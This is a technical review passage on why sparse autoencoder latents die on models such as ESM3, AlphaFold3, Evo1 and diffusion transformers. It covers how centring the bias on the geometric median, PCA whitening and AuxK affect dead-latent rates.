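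Test length matters little here, unlike for latents that are merely rare. Raising $N$ from 10,000 to 1 million only lowers the ReLU rate at $\gamma = 5$ from 23% to 17%. Width matters more under TopK. At $\gamma = 5$ and $k = 64$, the formula gives about 480 live latents in a dictionary of 8,192 and about 810 in one of 65,536, so making the dictionary eight times wider adds only about 330 live latents before training.

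### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. Dead rates rose steadily with $\gamma$ at every width and $k$ they tried, and the TopK formula became accurate above a $\gamma$ of about 3. They then measured dead latents at random initialisation in 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, where 1 would mean that $\gamma$ ranks the layers perfectly by dead rate. They had fitted nothing to the data, so these correlations strongly support the explanation.

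The result depends on measuring $\gamma$ after rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length. Lengthening a token's vector multiplies all its pre-activations by the same factor. This leaves their ranking unchanged but inflates $\sigma$, which makes $\gamma$ look smaller. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, rescaling raised $\gamma$ by a factor of up to 17. Without it, the correlation within that model was −0.61, so layers with higher $\gamma$ seemed to have fewer dead latents.

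The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths where activations have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. With normal signals, the largest of 100,000 values is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. On layer 29 of ESM3, the median of this maximum across 5,000 random directions was 8.0 standard deviations. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead by the formula, but a few extreme inputs activate it on this layer. Some ESM3 and ESM2 layers had 5 to 15% fewer dead latents under ReLU than predicted. The latents that stay alive because of heavy tails may hardly train, since a latent that activates on a few inputs in 100,000 gets very little gradient.

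$\gamma$ depends on the data as well as the model. The activations for all the vision models, and for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures from ten categories. Such uniform inputs could make activations vary less around their mean than more varied photographs would, which would raise $\gamma$. The high dead rates for vision may therefore be partly due to the dataset.

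### Fast and slow recovery

A large mean would do no lasting harm if training quickly moved the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ to it. To see how quickly the bias moves, Simon and colleagues trained small dictionaries on artificial data for up to 2 million steps, or about 8 billion inputs.

At $\gamma = 20$, latents that were positive but too small to enter the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, even when the researchers froze the bias. At the start, the latents best aligned with the mean are active on every input and learn to reconstruct the mean. Because their decoder directions have length one, they need large activations to do this, which raises the threshold for other latents to enter the top $k$. Once they reproduce the whole mean, their activations shrink, the threshold drops sharply and other latents enter.

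Latents with only negative pre-activations revived much more slowly, and none revived when the bias was frozen. Their revival time depends on how quickly the bias approaches the mean. At a $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had moved about 90% of the way at a $\gamma$ of 20, but only 50 to 70% at 30 or more. In the runs with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead at the end.

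The bias is slow for two reasons. First, the SAE subtracts it directly, so it has to move the full distance to the mean activation. The SAE multiplies encoder weights by the input, so when the input is large, a small change in a weight has a large effect. AlphaFold3's mean activation has a length of about 80,000. Even if this were spread evenly over all 384 coordinates, each entry of the bias would have to move by about 4,100. Second, an optimiser such as Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At 0.001, the highest rate the researchers tried, the bias would need about 4 million steps, but their runs on real activations lasted between 100,000 and 1 million.

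The live latents also remove the error that would otherwise train the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents at $\gamma = 20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the latents were trained too, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

The starting dead rate therefore depends on $\gamma$, but the recovery time depends on the length of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead latents, but ESM3's mean is 160 times shorter. After the same amount of training, ESM3 was down to 83% and AlphaFold3 was still at 98%. AlphaFold3's rate is well above the 72% in the paper's opening comparison with GPT-2. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 72% may come from a longer run or one with AuxK.

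### Why AuxK helps only up to a point

AuxK gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, yet in these experiments it surprisingly reduced mainly the number of permanently negative latents. The bias learned the mean no faster with AuxK than without it, so faster learning of the mean doesn't explain the reduction.

The explanation is that the falling activations that make room in the top $k$ also push some latents below zero, where they get stuck. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. At $\gamma = 2$ it hardly happened. At 14, the rise in permanently negative latents was 29% as large as the fall in latents that had lost the competition for the top $k$, and at 20 it was 50% as large. At 30 the two almost cancelled out, so the total stayed nearly flat even though many individual latents changed state. On layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents that had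 lost the competition fell by 79 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 76.

During this period, AuxK gives a gradient to latents that have not made the top $k$, which helps them stay above zero. It prevented nearly all collateral death up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but almost none at 30. At 30, most of the negative latents had been negative from the start, so AuxK could not have helped them anyway. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK reduced the final dead rate from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off.

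AuxK can apparently succeed at high $\gamma$, but only after long training or under favourable settings. On artificial data with a $\gamma$ of 40, one run with AuxK reached nearly zero dead latents after about 800,000 steps. In another set of runs with the same $\gamma$ and a much wider dictionary, AuxK left more than 84% of latents dead at all but the highest learning rate.

### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

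If the mean is the cause, initializing $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the mean should prevent these deaths. The pre-activation becomes $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, the shift disappears, and every latent starts out positive on some inputs. This takes very little compute, since it needs only a sample of activations before training.

Without AuxK, centring reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training. Centring made little difference on models with a low $\gamma$, such as GPT-2. These results are better evidence than the correlation across layers, because only the starting bias changed, not the activations or the recipe.

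In four of the 19 models, however, the arithmetic mean is a poor centre because a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors pull it away from the typical token. The geometric median, which OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, is much less sensitive to these tokens. The table shows the percentage of latents dead at initialisation, for the layer in each model where the choice of centre mattered most.

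| Model | Layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 3 | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 4 | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| ModernBERT (language) | 16 | 55.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 20 | 34.5 | 88.3 | 0.0 |

Centring on the arithmetic mean was worse than not centring in three of the four model types. Estimating the geometric median took only 500 tokens.

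The table also shows that even in GPT-2, a third of latents at layer 11 started out dead without centring. Dictionaries on language models end up with few dead latents partly because latents that start out dead recover.

The extra live latents on ESM3 were useful. Simon and colleagues used dictionaries with $k = 16$ and counted how many of 187 known biological concepts, such as annotated parts of proteins, had at least one latent that identified them well.

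| Latents | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. The researchers chose the 187 concepts from 833 because an earlier protein model already represented them at least moderately well. This selection still allows a fair comparison between the dictionaries, but the counts don't measure how much of biology they cover.

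A latent can be alive without having a clear meaning. A second test on ESM3 measured the similarity among the inputs that activate each latent most strongly. About 5,000 of the 8,192 latents in the centred dictionary had a similarity score above zero, compared with roughly 1,500 without centring. Since almost all the centred latents were alive, about 3,000 of them were alive but had no measurable theme.

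Centring also doesn't prevent latents from dying during training. In a centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of latents, although none had started out dead.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Evo1, a genome model, was the only case where centring failed at the middle layer. Centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training with it. All of these remaining dead latents had positive pre-activations on some inputs but never entered the top $k$.

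The reason is that four of Evo1's 4,096 principal directions (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) account for 99% of the variance. Suppose one direction dominates, and two latents have components of 0.5 and 0.2 along it. Their pre-activations stay in a ratio of about 5 to 2, so the latent with the 0.5 component ranks higher whenever both are positive. When thousands of latents share a handful of signals, a minority of them ranks highest on every input. This competition is a plausible explanation for why low-rank activations lead to dead latents on Llama's attention outputs, a question Wang and colleagues had left open.

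PCA whitening removes the imbalance by subtracting the mean, rotating the activations into their principal directions and dividing each direction by its standard deviation, so that all directions vary equally. On Evo1, this reduced the dead rate at initialisation to zero. When Simon and colleagues gradually increased the strength of whitening, the dead rate fell steadily, reaching zero at about 60% of full strength. The table shows the worst layer after centring in some of their models.

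| Model and layer | Effective rank (% of dimensions) | Dead, no preprocessing (%) | Dead, centred (%) | Dead, whitened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12 | 74.6 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22 | 98.1 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30 | 55.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44 | 98.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
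| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. This threshold is a warning sign rather than a strict rule, since three of the eight models below it had almost no dead latents after centring.

These percentages are not comparable with the 60% that Wang and colleagues reported for Llama's attention outputs, because Simon and colleagues calculate effective rank from the variances, which are the squares of the singular values that Wang and colleagues use. When one of 4,096 directions holds 90% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, effective rank is about 0.08% if calculated from variances and 83% if calculated from singular values. The variance-based measure is therefore much better at detecting the kind of dominance that kills latents on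 Evo1.

### What whitening costs

If the SAE's loss is computed on whitened activations, errors are scaled by each direction's spread, so low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. The SAE may then use latents to reconstruct noise. Simon and colleagues mention this drawback and prefer centring where it is enough.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) measured the trade-off on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the sparse probing score by 7.3% and lowered explained variance by 5.2%. It made no significant difference to two other tests, which remove latents linked to a concept and check the effect. The gains were larger for ReLU SAEs. None of the five scores measures dead latents, so it is unclear whether whitening helped by keeping more latents alive.

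By their description, the SAE encodes whitened activations, but unlike in ordinary whitening, they convert the reconstruction back to the original space before calculating the loss. The loss still gives more weight to the dominant directions, so equal weighting of errors can't explain the improvement. This method might also prevent dead latents on models like Evo1 without changing what the SAE is trained to reconstruct, though Simon and colleagues didn't test that.

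In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) had already used whitening to reduce dead latents in TopK SAEs trained on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer (a transformer that generates images by removing noise). Before whitening, more than 99% of latents were dead, even with AuxK, though fewer than 1,000 live latents could still explain over 60% of the variance. Whitening reduced the dead share to under 30%.

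Shabalin and colleagues got similar results on FLUX.1 by rescaling each coordinate separately, without the rotation. On Evo1, the same method only reduced the dead rate from 73% to 49%. This is probably because FLUX.1's dominant directions coincide with individual coordinates, so rescaling those coordinates is enough, while Evo1's are spread across many. Both methods also remove the mean, so the FLUX.1 results don't show how much of the problem came from the offset and how much from the uneven variance.

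In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used TopK with AuxK on a text-to-image diffusion model and found no dead latents after training. Their dictionary had only 5,120 latents, with $k = 10$, and they trained it on the updates that one block makes to the residual stream, rather than on the full stream.

### A possible offset in the Llama experiments

Both causes may have affected the TopK dictionaries trained on Llama's attention outputs. Wang and colleagues initialized the encoder and decoder biases at zero, and the encoder in their equations doesn't subtract a shared bias. Any large mean in the attention outputs would therefore have shifted the pre-activations from the start. Their effective rank would not have reflected such a mean, because they subtracted the mean before computing the rank.

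This is an inference, and one result limits how large the offset could have been. At layer 15 and $k = 50$, AuxK left only about 55 of 32,768 latents dead. If AuxK can't revive permanently negative latents, very few can have started that way, and the ReLU formula then puts $\gamma$ at no more than about 1.8. An offset of that size could still matter under TopK. The TopK formula would give about 50% of latents dead at the start, and the plain dictionary ended with 49% dead. The match may well be a coincidence, since the formula is unreliable at such a low $\gamma$ and doesn't describe the end of training.

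An offset could also partly explain why Active Subspace Initialisation works. Projecting the encoder directions onto the strongest directions of variation removes any part of the mean that lies outside them, so the method may have reduced the shifts as a side effect. Training the same dictionary with its bias at the geometric median would show how many latents died because of the offset.

### JumpReLU on the same models

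Simon and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs, aiming for an L0 of 64. Centring reduced the dead rate from 63% to zero on the vision model DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The dead rate also reached zero on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but only with an L0 above 640. The AlphaFold3 SAE had no dead latents because it was no longer sparse, with more latents active on each input than the 384 dimensions of the model's activations.

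Simon and colleagues conclude that JumpReLU's thresholds can't maintain sparsity on such extreme activations. A simpler explanation may be that the band around each threshold was too narrow for activations of that scale. The researchers used Google DeepMind's band of 0.001, which DeepMind had chosen for activations with a mean squared length of one, but they say they didn't rescale their own activations. If that includes the JumpReLU runs, the band was tiny compared with AlphaFold3's pre-activations. The thresholds would then hardly have trained, which can leave an SAE that isn't sparse.

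### Centring on two diffusion transformers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) tested centring in *D-Scope* by training 150 SAEs with 18,432 latents each on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They compared ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK with AuxK, and JumpReLU without a loss for reviving latents. They report utilisation, the share of latents active at least once in the 256,000 training tokens before the saved checkpoint.

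| Model and layer | Starting bias | ReLU with L1 (%) | TopK (%) | JumpReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, 2 | Zero | 3.4 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| | Mean | 24.5 | 35.0 | 1.9 |
| | Geometric median | 25.1 | 97.9 | 1.9 |
| SANA-Sprint, 14 | Zero | 19.9 | 78.2 | 12.3 |
| | Mean | 85.7 | 99.8 | 24.0 |
| | Geometric median | 84.5 | 99.8 | 22.2 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 2 | Zero | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| | Mean | 9.9 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
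| | Geometric median | 10.0 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 14 | Zero | 8.7 | 65.5 | 3.6 |
| | Mean | 37.8 | 95.5 | 9.4 |
| | Geometric median | 38.1 | 95.5 | 9.2 |

Centring increased utilisation in every matched comparison. It was usually enough for TopK, whose median utilisation after centring was about 99% across both models and all five layers, but not for JumpReLU, whose utilisation still ranged from 0.6% to 24%.

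Some latents for rare objects probably look unused because the window of 256,000 tokens is short and neighbouring parts of an image resemble one another, but this can't explain most of the gap. In the ReLU dictionary on layer 14 of SANA-Sprint that started at the mean, utilisation was 85.7%, and 88.1% of latents were active somewhere in 10,000 new images, or about 10 million tokens. JumpReLU's figures at layer 14 also stayed low in the longer test, where only 24% of latents in its mean-centred SANA-Sprint dictionary were active in at least 64 of the 10,000 images, compared with 99% for TopK.

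Only the TopK runs had AuxK, so the comparison doesn't show that JumpReLU itself causes dead latents. It does suggest that subtracting a shared bias before encoding, as all these SAEs do, is not enough to keep JumpReLU latents alive. The band was again 0.001 wide, but Xu and colleagues rescaled activations to a typical length of about 34 in one input setting and about 1,152 in another. Relative to the activations, the band was therefore about 34 or 1,152 times narrower than DeepMind's, and a latent just below its threshold would have had much less chance of getting a gradient.

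Some of the JumpReLU dictionaries were not very sparse either. On layer 26 of SANA-Sprint, the mean-centred one used only about 1,030 latents, fewer than the 1,152 dimensions of the activations, and an average of 222 were active at once. It still explained 93% of the variance.

TopK's low utilisation at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt resembles the results on the first layers of ESM3 and DINOv3-7B, where a few directions held most of the variance. Without centring, about 280 latents explained 99.97% of the variance there. Whitening would be the obvious remedy to try, but it wasn't among the study's five input settings.

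At layer 2 of SANA-Sprint, TopK reached 98% utilisation when started from the geometric median but 35% when started from the mean. A few extreme tokens could have distorted the mean, as in ModernBERT. However, the ReLU dictionaries at the same layer did equally well from either starting point, and Xu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

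Xu and colleagues also tested whether the additional latents helped with image editing. They searched each layer-14 dictionary for the latent that best matched a phrase such as "red dress" and added its decoder direction to the activations while the model generated the picture. For ReLU and JumpReLU, centring made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many latents available to search, and the edits matched the request better in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK already had more than 12,000 latents available without centring, and adding thousands more did not consistently improve the edits.
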